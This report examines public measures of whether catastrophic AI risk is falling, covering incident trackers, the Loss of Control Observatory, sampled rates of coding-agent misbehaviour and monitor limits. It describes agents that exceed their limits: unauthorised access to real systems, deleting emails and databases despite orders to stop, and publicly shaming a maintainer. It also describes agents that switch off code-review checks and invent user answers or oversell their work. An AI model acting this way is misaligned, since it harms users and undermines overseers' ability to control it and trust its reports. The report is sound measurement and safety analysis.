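# Public measures of whether catastrophic AI risk is falling

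## Why falling risk is hard to observe

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, but definitions of that scale differ. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counted harm as catastrophic at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in its first safety framework (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Forecasting surveys often ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity, while Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. One of these events can become less likely while another becomes more likely, so readers can't assess a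 claim that the risk is falling without knowing which threshold it uses. Kasirzadeh also warns that a company could argue for a higher death toll as the threshold to place its system in a lower risk class and escape stricter rules.

Catastrophic AI risk has two main sources, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. At the extreme, it leads to loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct the system. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, covers both, along with systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. Some routes to catastrophe do not fit neatly under either source. Kasirzadeh mentions an arms race between states set off by AI development, and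 groups of models that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's example of a similar quantity is the risk that an offender will reoffend, which statisticians infer from observable facts such as criminal history. Indicators of AI risk are likewise observable quantities used as evidence of the underlying risk. The inference can fail because an indicator lacks validity, meaning it changes with something other than the risk, or because it lacks reliability, meaning two assessors reach different answers about the same system.

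### What a quiet record can prove

The most obvious indicator, the absence of a catastrophe, provides very little evidence about whether risk is falling. No catastrophe has reached any of the thresholds above in the four years since ChatGPT brought this kind of AI to a mass public in November 2022.

Suppose the risk is the same every year, p, and the years are independent. The chance of four quiet years is then (1 − p)^4. By the usual 95% standard, the record excludes any p so high that four quiet years would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^4 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Four quiet years are therefore compatible with any annual risk up to 53%. The bound comes down slowly:

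| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on a constant annual risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Doctors also have to estimate the risk of events they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons of a rule that the statistician James Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffers a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts this "rule of three" to samples above 30, and for four years without a catastrophe it would give a useless upper bound of 75% per year. A surgeon can tighten the bound by operating on more patients, but the record of AI catastrophes grows by only one year at a time. Counting conversations with AI instead of years does not help much. If people use AI as much next year as in all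 earlier years combined, the same rule allows an average of up to three catastrophes next year.

It would be a mistake to plan as if the annual risk were 53%, because that figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. A 53% annual risk would make a catastrophe within ten years almost certain, and four years without one can't support that conclusion. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse predictions and decisions later. They advise analysts to put everything they know into the prior, the probability they hold before looking at the data.

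Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Four such years in a row have a probability of 96% if the annual risk is 1%, and 66% if it is 10%. Someone who thought these two estimates equally likely in 2022 should now put about 59% on the lower one. A larger shift would require other evidence.

### Risk that changes from month to month

All of this assumes that the risk stays constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. Developers release more capable systems every few months, and people give them more responsibility each time.

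For a changing risk, analysts use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short interval dt with hazard λ, the chance that the event does not happen is about 1 − λdt. Multiplying these chances over a longer period gives a survival probability of e^(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over that period. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year, so H is 0.12 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap between H and the probability widens as H grows, and a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

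Gan applies this to a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies. The example covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability of catastrophe in the example is 75% if companies go at full speed. In Gan's version, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months.

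An observer inside that scenario would have about a 71% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first 15 months, but would then face about a 65% chance of one in the next three months. Gan took the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data, and assumed the steep rise. The scenario's 75% total risk is also high compared with other figures Gan cites: one forecasting group's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. But the problem would remain with a lower total, because if risk climbs steeply with capability, the longest quiet stretch still comes just before the most dangerous one.

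A clean record is therefore evidence mainly about systems like those that produced it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, uses the record of earlier Claude models as evidence. The company argued that warning signs would have appeared after release if any of them had pursued dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight than before, however, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases. It also conceded that a misaligned model could in principle avoid noticeable misbehaviour for many months for fear of discovery, in which case good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment, though it thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Mythos Preview's predecessor. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies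 change suddenly with scale.

### The parts of the risk

Because total risk can't be observed directly, it helps to look at its parts. According to Anthropic's update, a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, and the likelihood of this depends on the model's capabilities and how people use it. This suggests four parts: what systems can do, what they tend to do, how well safeguards hold, and how widely people use the systems. Safeguards are measures that make harmful use or behaviour harder, such as filters, refusal training and monitoring. In cases of misuse, a person initiates the attempt, and the model's tendency is how readily it complies.

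Multiplying the parts gives a rough estimate of the expected number of catastrophes per year. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Part | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes tasks a year | 10 million | 200 million |
| Tasks with a harmful attempt | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Of those, attempts that end in catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
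| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The newer system attempts harm a tenth as often, but its failures are more often disastrous, so the risk in each task has only halved. People use the system twenty times as much, so the yearly risk has gone up tenfold. Real systems are more complicated than this calculation. A more capable model may be better at getting around safeguards, and thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so many could fail at once.

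In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but in the same document judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, especially at the kind of software work that helps in evading restrictions, and people gave it more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountain guides, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the skilled guide can take them on harder climbs.

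A published rating can also change when the risk itself has not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results published on 1 September, raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Measured behaviour had not clearly worsened. On the company's automated audit, the model did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. These ratings are not a direct measure of the danger, because they also reflect what the company has learned about gaps in its knowledge.

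### Three claims about falling risk

The claim that AI risk is falling can mean that each system is safer than the last, that a catastrophe in any given year is becoming less likely, or that the chance of one ever happening is going down. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The invented table separates risk per system from risk per year. A less artificial example is the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap the existential risk that each company may incur at 1% a month. If three companies stayed exactly at that cap for a year, the cumulative hazard would be 0.36 and the probability of catastrophe about 30%, even though every company had complied.

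Risk per year can also fall while total risk rises because some risks grow with time and others do not. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Step risk comes with an event, such as the creation of the first AI far more capable than people, and does not grow with the time spent waiting for it. Suppose that reaching some level of capability carries a step hazard of 0.20, and that running AI systems along the way adds a state hazard of 0.05 a year. If developers get there in one year, the probability of catastrophe is 22%. If they take two years and the step hazard is split evenly between them, the probability in the first year drops to 14%. An annual indicator would then show a marked improvement,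 even though the total probability over both years rises to 26%.

This leaves out whatever people learn in the extra year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same accounting and concludes that the balance depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, but what people learn cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which lowers the total probability from 75% to about 40%. However, Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%, and points out that nobody has measured that productivity. Claims about total future risk matter most of the three, but they are the hardest to support with published numbers because they all depend on a guess of this kind.

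### Four questions for any measure

Judging a public measure of AI risk means asking whether it tracks the risk, whether interested parties can game it, how late it arrives, and whether people who disagree about AI would accept it.

Whether a measure tracks risk is a question of validity. With the breakdown above, one can ask which part of the risk the measure follows and how the other parts are changing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses test scores as indirect evidence about the quantities in a risk model, and accepts a test only if its tasks match behaviour in the harm scenario. Even a relevant test can no longer distinguish between models once they score close to 100%. Raw counts can also mislead, since the number of reported incidents can rise simply because more people use AI.

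Gaming has a long history outside AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities try to use it for control. In the early 1980s the British government set targets for sterling M3, a broad measure of the money supply, because it had seemed to move with inflation. M3 then overshot its targets while inflation fell. The relationship broke down without anyone needing to cheat, partly because the government had also lifted controls on banks.

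Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the greater the pressure to falsify it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Schools in Atlanta came under heavy pressure to raise test scores, and in 2011 state investigators reported that 178 teachers and principals had taken part in cheating that included correcting pupils' answer sheets. AI developers have similar reasons to want good results. They can train a model towards a known safety test, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to pressure whoever judges their risk, and thinks it difficult to build an institution that can resist.

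Some measures change before a harm occurs (leading indicators), and others change only afterward (lagging indicators). Economists treat building permits as a leading indicator of the economy and unemployment as a lagging one. For AI, deaths and damage are lagging indicators, and the AI Futures Project notes that evaluating risk after the fact does not work when a single failure is irreversible. It contrasts its proposed risk figure of 1% a month with the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. The aviation industry can also learn from crashes, because flying continues after each one.

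*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in AI capability. It proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete and the extent to which companies deploy agents in critical work. These measures would track capability and use, but would provide little evidence about how the systems tend to behave or whether safeguards work.

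An incident can go unrecorded for months after it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. One case dated from January 2026, but staff found it only in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A count of such incidents made in the spring would therefore have been zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none, and the same advice applies to reports of AI incidents.

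Whether people accept a measure of risk depends partly on trust. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, even though METR had seen private material. But people who start with estimates of catastrophic risk as far apart as 5% and 75% can accept every figure in a document and still disagree about which one matters. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview reported both the best-aligned model so far and a higher overall risk, so an optimist and a pessimist could each quote it correctly. To settle their disagreement, they would have had to choose a measure before seeing the result.

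## Counts of publicly reported incidents

A count of past incidents is the simplest measure that two sides could choose in advance. Anyone can check each case, and the count does not depend on a company's opinion of its own models. But the count rises when AI is used more, when journalists take more interest, and when editors find time to work through old stories. Its value as evidence about risk depends on how well these causes can be separated.

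### Turning news into numbers

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and specialists send in reports, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field. Until 2022 the yearly figure stayed below 100. Human review improves the records but is slow, and coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so a recent year's total tends to grow after it is first published. A fair comparison of two years would use totals taken the same length of time after each year ended.

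The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news stories in many languages. It picks up far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. The monitor's count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025, and the six-month average was 326.

Automated logging produces some odd entries, such as news about another count. In August 2026, newspapers reported that a British project had counted more than 300 cases in July of AI systems escaping their users' control. The OECD's software logged this news as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because the article described harms that had already happened.

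MIT's incident tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort the reports by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. More reliable AI systems could explain that fall, but so could a large increase in scams with no change in reliability. MIT advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative, since reporting is voluntary and the model sometimes misclassifies cases. The tracker's categories can also change. An older version rated harm in 13 categories, and the current one uses 10.

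Most incidents these trackers count have little to do with catastrophic risk. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political influence, and 19 concerned false citations and similar errors in formal records. Only 11 concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), cybersecurity and related misuse. A large fall in scams would lower the total even if agents were becoming more dangerous.

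### How editors' work creates false trends

Some of those 148 entries described events from outside that period. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some came from older reporting and some from deliberate searches, and warns against reading the clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. For example, reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage and then work backwards in time. As a result, the batch contains at least 15 entries about Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 entries on political influence.

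Most of the dated entries in the batch describe events from before May 2026. Of the 119 dated entries numbered 1471 to 1592, 41 describe events from May to July 2026, 31 describe events from earlier in 2026, and 47 describe events from before 2026, including one from 2020. A chart by date of entry would put all 119 in the same three months.

A chart by date of event, by contrast, undercounts incidents in the latest months until the editors add the missing ones. Several notable incidents with AI agents from late July missed the roundup's cutoff and will appear only in the next one.

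### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for evidence that bears more directly on catastrophic risk. It searches posts on X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals. People post screenshots and links there when an AI system does something alarming, and news-based trackers mostly miss these posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

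To count incidents for *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) first collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search terms ranged from "exfiltrate" to "yikes". Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this produced 3,391,950 posts. They then used a cheap language model to discard the clearly irrelevant posts, instructing it to keep any doubtful ones, which left 183,420.

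A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these posts with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. This time the model had strict instructions to choose the lower score when unsure, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and give zero to posts without a transcript. About one in 205 posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or more.

Finally, the researchers removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked the larger groups by hand. Without this step, a single story, about an agent that deleted emails belonging to Meta's Summer Yue despite commands to stop, would have been counted 112 times among the 895 posts.

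Some duplicates seem to remain in the count. The study counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although the researchers describe one in their notes as a later report of a database deletion and another as a follow-up on a deleted codebase, both already counted. The database deletion also appears to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that a post's date can differ from the incident's.

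Most of the incidents only just qualified:

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence of apparent misalignment or concealment, but partial, minor or open to doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
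| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert | 0 |

The total would have been 182 with a threshold of 6 instead of 5. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

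None of the 698 incidents scored 9, and the researchers detected no catastrophic case. By the rule of three, the true share of 9s could still be as high as about one in 230.

Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but one coding agent destroyed the infrastructure behind 2.5 years of students' submissions, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the more damaging cases may have come from agents that misunderstood instructions rather than pursued a hidden aim.

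### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the consensus was usually an average of the two experts' scores, which is less erratic than one person's judgment.

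A sample of 52 posts is too small to show how many false alarms the system raises at full scale. If the model wrongly passed one post in 1,000, a test on 52 posts would very probably miss the error, but the 183,420 screened posts would yield about 183 false reports, a fifth of the 895. A constant error rate would inflate the total much more than the trend, though, because the number of screened posts grew only 1.7-fold during the study.

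Over the same period the number of incidents grew 4.9 times, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, while posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew only 1.3 times. The rise in incidents remained statistically significant when the researchers controlled for both kinds of post, so more talk about AI on X does not explain it. They list several possible explanations that their data cannot separate: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and a greater tendency to misbehave.

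Progress in AI could also raise the scores. The scoring model gives a low score whenever an ordinary mistake could plausibly explain the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that this explanation becomes less plausible for some behaviour as models get better at understanding instructions. For example, deleting a folder may look like defiance in 2027 even if it would have looked like a mistake in 2025.

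### The figures since March

The Observatory's next widely reported figures came out on 28 August 2026. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically written brief from a Chinese news site. In the 30 days to 7 August, the average reached a record 11.3 incidents a day.

The published study recorded an average of 10.0 incidents a day over its last 32 days, in late winter, compared with 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. Headlines focused on the near doubling from June to July, but if the method stayed the same, the count had first fallen by about half between late winter and June, and July only returned it to its old level. That is hard to reconcile with a report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), that the Observatory regarded the latest two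 months as its highest so far. The Observatory may have changed its scoring or revised the earlier months' figures, in which case the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Outlets also disagree about the period covered by the Observatory's total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attributes more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone, whereas DoNews gives 1,664 as the cumulative total up to 9 August. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) dates the start of monitoring to November, and the data in the published study go back to October 2025. The total therefore most likely covers all incidents recorded since autumn 2025. If so, the Observatory recorded 966 incidents in the 150 days after the study ended, an average of 6.4 a day. This also suggests that the daily rate was lower in spring.

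### The missing denominator

An increase in incidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened. The number of recorded incidents, N, is the product of three quantities:

N = E × r × q

Here E is the exposure, r is the rate of incidents per use, and q is the share of incidents that someone notices and posts about and that the Observatory finds. Of the four quantities, only N is public.

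Suppose that people used agents six times as much at the end of the study as at the start, and that q stayed the same. Incidents grew 4.9 times, so the rate per use changed by a factor of 4.9/6, or about 0.82. Each use would have become about 18% less likely to produce an incident, even as the count rose almost fivefold. The sixfold growth is only an assumption, and other assumptions lead to very different conclusions:

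| Growth in agent use | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | +188% |
| 3 times | +63% |
| 4.9 times | none |
| 6 times | −18% |
| 10 times | −51% |

The top row applies if agent use grew only as fast as posts about scheming, but it probably grew faster. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents that features in several of the incidents, came out in November 2025, after the study had begun. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released more capable models for agent work in the following months.

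The result also depends on what counts as a use. If sessions tripled and agents took twice as many actions in each, total actions grew sixfold. Incidents per session would then have risen by 63%, while incidents per action would have fallen by 18%. The rate per session is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task, but the rate per action would be a fairer way to compare the behaviour of two models.

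Changes in reporting have just as large an effect. If use grew sixfold and people also became 50% more likely to report an incident, the number of incidents per use fell by about 46%. If people instead became half as likely to report one, the number of incidents per use rose by 63%.

No public denominator for incident counts measures how much AI is used. The OECD says that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but more stories about share prices or new products would also lower that share. A survey in the AI Index has a better denominator because it measures the share of organisations that report having had an AI incident. That share was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. Among the organisations with incidents, however, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey did not adjust for how much more these organisations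 were using AI.

The companies that run the models hold the data needed to calculate a rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that without developers' internal monitoring data, they cannot tell how many incidents their count misses. Companies can examine this data at scale, as Anthropic did when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. Their records also contain far more incidents than the public sees. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. A company could publish a rate by counting the misbehaviour in a random sample of sessions, which would not depend on what users choose to post.

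### Gaming and delay

People could easily manipulate the Observatory's count if anything important depended on it. At July's level, ten convincing fake screenshots a day would double the count. The scoring model checks for signs of fakery, and links to shared chats are hard to forge. But agents do much of their work outside chat windows, where a screenshot may be the only evidence.

Lowering the count would be easier still and would not require lying. Some incidents came to light only because the user could read the model's reasoning, which a developer could hide. Employers could forbid staff to post transcripts, as many already do through confidentiality rules. X could restrict researchers' access to posts, and its owner also develops Grok, a chatbot that appears in several of the incidents.

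Public attention can change the count even if nobody manipulates it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an August 2026 analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes several incidents made public over the previous few weeks in which advanced models broke out of their limits and acted on real systems. Users who had read about these incidents may have been quicker to recognise and post about similar behaviour. This could account for part of the rise in July, although nobody has measured how much.

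News-based counts are harder to flood with fakes because editors or journalists screen the reports, but they depend on what companies choose to reveal. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of agents going rogue, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. A company that discloses nothing adds fewer incidents to the public record, so simply ranking companies by number of incidents would reward silence. Laws that require reports would reduce this problem, but only for the companies and events they cover.

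The lag varies greatly between trackers. Summer Yue's agent deleted the emails on 23 February 2026, and the 112 posts about it appeared within 17 days. The AI Incident Database added the case only after the start of May, more than two months later. The Observatory can in principle detect a new incident within minutes of a post, but it took four weeks to publish its July total. Neither tracker can record what a company has not yet found or disclosed. OpenAI rated two of the incidents it published in October as critical, but according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

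### What a falling count would prove

The AI Incident Database count dipped in 2022, but an analysis cited by RockCyber, a cybersecurity firm, attributed the dip to limited collection rather than fewer incidents. The published numbers don't show whether the Observatory's low figure for June 2026 is similarly misleading or whether agents behaved better for a few months.

A fall in reported incidents would be more convincing if the Observatory kept its search terms, scoring model and threshold fixed, or rescored old posts whenever it changed one of them. There would also need to be evidence that people were using agents at least as much as before and were no less willing to post about them. A developer could help by checking what share of the incidents in its own logs had appeared on X, and whether that share was shrinking.

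Even a fall that passed all these tests would show only that users were noticing less misbehaviour. Users can report an agent that deletes their files, but they can't report a model's hidden aims if they never notice them, so better concealment would lower the count, as would better alignment. The mix of scores offers a partial check, since skilled deception should first appear as a growing share of serious cases. Eastern Eye reports that this share has been growing, although most incidents still cause no significant harm. A fall in the total after such growth would be less reassuring than one that began with a decline in serious cases.

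Public reports are much better at proving that something happens than that it has stopped. Before the Observatory's study, most of the evidence that AI systems deceive people to reach a goal came from experiments, and critics could object that the researchers had designed the situation to produce deception. The posts on X include many apparent examples from ordinary work, such as an agent that made up data so that its user would "stop being angry". One well-documented case with a score of 9 would be important evidence whatever the denominator.

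## Misbehaviour rates and severity in real use

Incident counts lack a denominator because nobody posts about the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Researchers can get one by sampling sessions at random. They judge each session and divide the number that contain misbehaviour by the number they examined. In the formula N = E × r × q, the exposure E is then the sample size, and q, the share of incidents that come to light, depends on how well the judge spots misbehaviour rather than on what users choose to post. Researchers can test how well the judge does this, which lets them estimate r, the rate per use.

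Real sessions should also be less affected than laboratory tests by evaluation awareness, the problem that a model may behave differently if it detects a test. An agent fixing a developer's software has less evidence that it is being tested.

### Severe misbehaviour in coding sessions

In August 2026, researchers published misbehaviour rates from 8,600 sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software for a user. Some sessions came from the researchers' own work and the rest from a public dataset. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes that dataset, which holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers all agreed to share their logs and were early adopters, so they may not resemble other users.

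The team looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leading the user to believe that work is more complete, or better checked, than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use, or if it was either blatant and persistent or showed signs of bad intent. In one severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions returned nothing sixteen times, and the agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent switched off the rule requiring a review of its code, added the code to the project's main version, and switched the rule back on.

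Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from the team's descriptions and examples. The researchers revised them by hand after trying them on 100 random sessions, and chose Claude Opus 5 as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked severe verdicts by writing the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then deciding whether the verdict should stand. This check could remove false alarms but not find missed cases, because it covered only severe verdicts. The judge also had instructions to treat doubtful cases as not severe, so the true rates may be higher than the published ones.

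The team found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The 8,600 sessions weren't independent, so the 95% margin of error on the first figure is probably wider than the roughly 0.3 percentage points either way that independent sessions would give. A single developer accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that person's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without this developer's logs, the rate would have been about 1%.

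Many sessions contain no check that an agent could evade, which makes the overall rate hard to interpret. If a fifth of sessions contain a check and agents severely evade it in 9.5% of those, the overall rate is 1.9%. If developers then add checks until 30% of sessions have one, and severe evasion in those sessions falls to 8%, the overall rate rises to 2.4% even though agents evade checks less often when there is one. Sessions with a check would be a better denominator than all sessions.

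The researchers also published rates for each model but warned against comparing them, because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. People use different models for different jobs, so a model that gets the hardest tasks may look worse than one that only fixes typos. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) comes closer to this by starting its tests from the opening parts of real SWE-chat sessions. After filtering, about 31% of randomly chosen sessions would have come from one repository, so its researchers took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four from each. They also removed sessions with known misbehaviour. This design suits comparisons between models, but it can't show how often agents misbehave in real use.

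Comparisons over time have the same weakness, since both the models and the jobs change. Another group sorted misalignment in real coding sessions by type and found that the overall rate declined over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of cases. These two types could therefore have become either more or less common. For example, if the overall rate fell from 10% of sessions to 7% and their share rose from 20% to 30%, they would rise from 2% of sessions to 2.1%.

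### How many sessions it takes to detect a fall

Suppose the severe rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, a reduction of a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need n sessions in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 10,800 sessions per period. With only 8,600 per period, researchers would miss a fall of this size about three times in ten.

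The required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller or the behaviour gets rarer:

| Rate before | Rate after | Sessions needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.015% | 1.1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.75 in a million | 220 million |

These figures assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same repository tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. SWE-chat has about 25 sessions per repository. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between sessions in the same repository, the number of sessions needed rises by a factor of 2.2 (1 + 24 × 0.05) to about 24,000 per period, which is more than the whole dataset holds. Only AI companies have the hundreds of millions of transcripts needed to track behaviour as rare as one in a million.

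Measuring a trend also requires using the same judge throughout. A judge that wrongly marks one clean session in 200 as severe adds half a percentage point to the rate, as much as the fall in this example. Researchers can deal with this by running one judge over transcripts from both periods. Transcripts that mislead the judge are a harder problem. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own cybersecurity incidents, the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the most worrying case. The model had reasoned at length that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

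Sceptics might accept a sampled rate more readily than most other measures, because they can read the SWE-chat transcripts and the rubrics and run their own judge. But AI companies can also read the rubrics and could train a model to avoid exactly the behaviours described in them.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

An average rate gives little information about the worst cases, which the testing organisation METR catalogues in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each on overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stayed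 within the bounds of the task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 scores incidents within each tier, although seven of the 44 involve Opus 4.7 itself.

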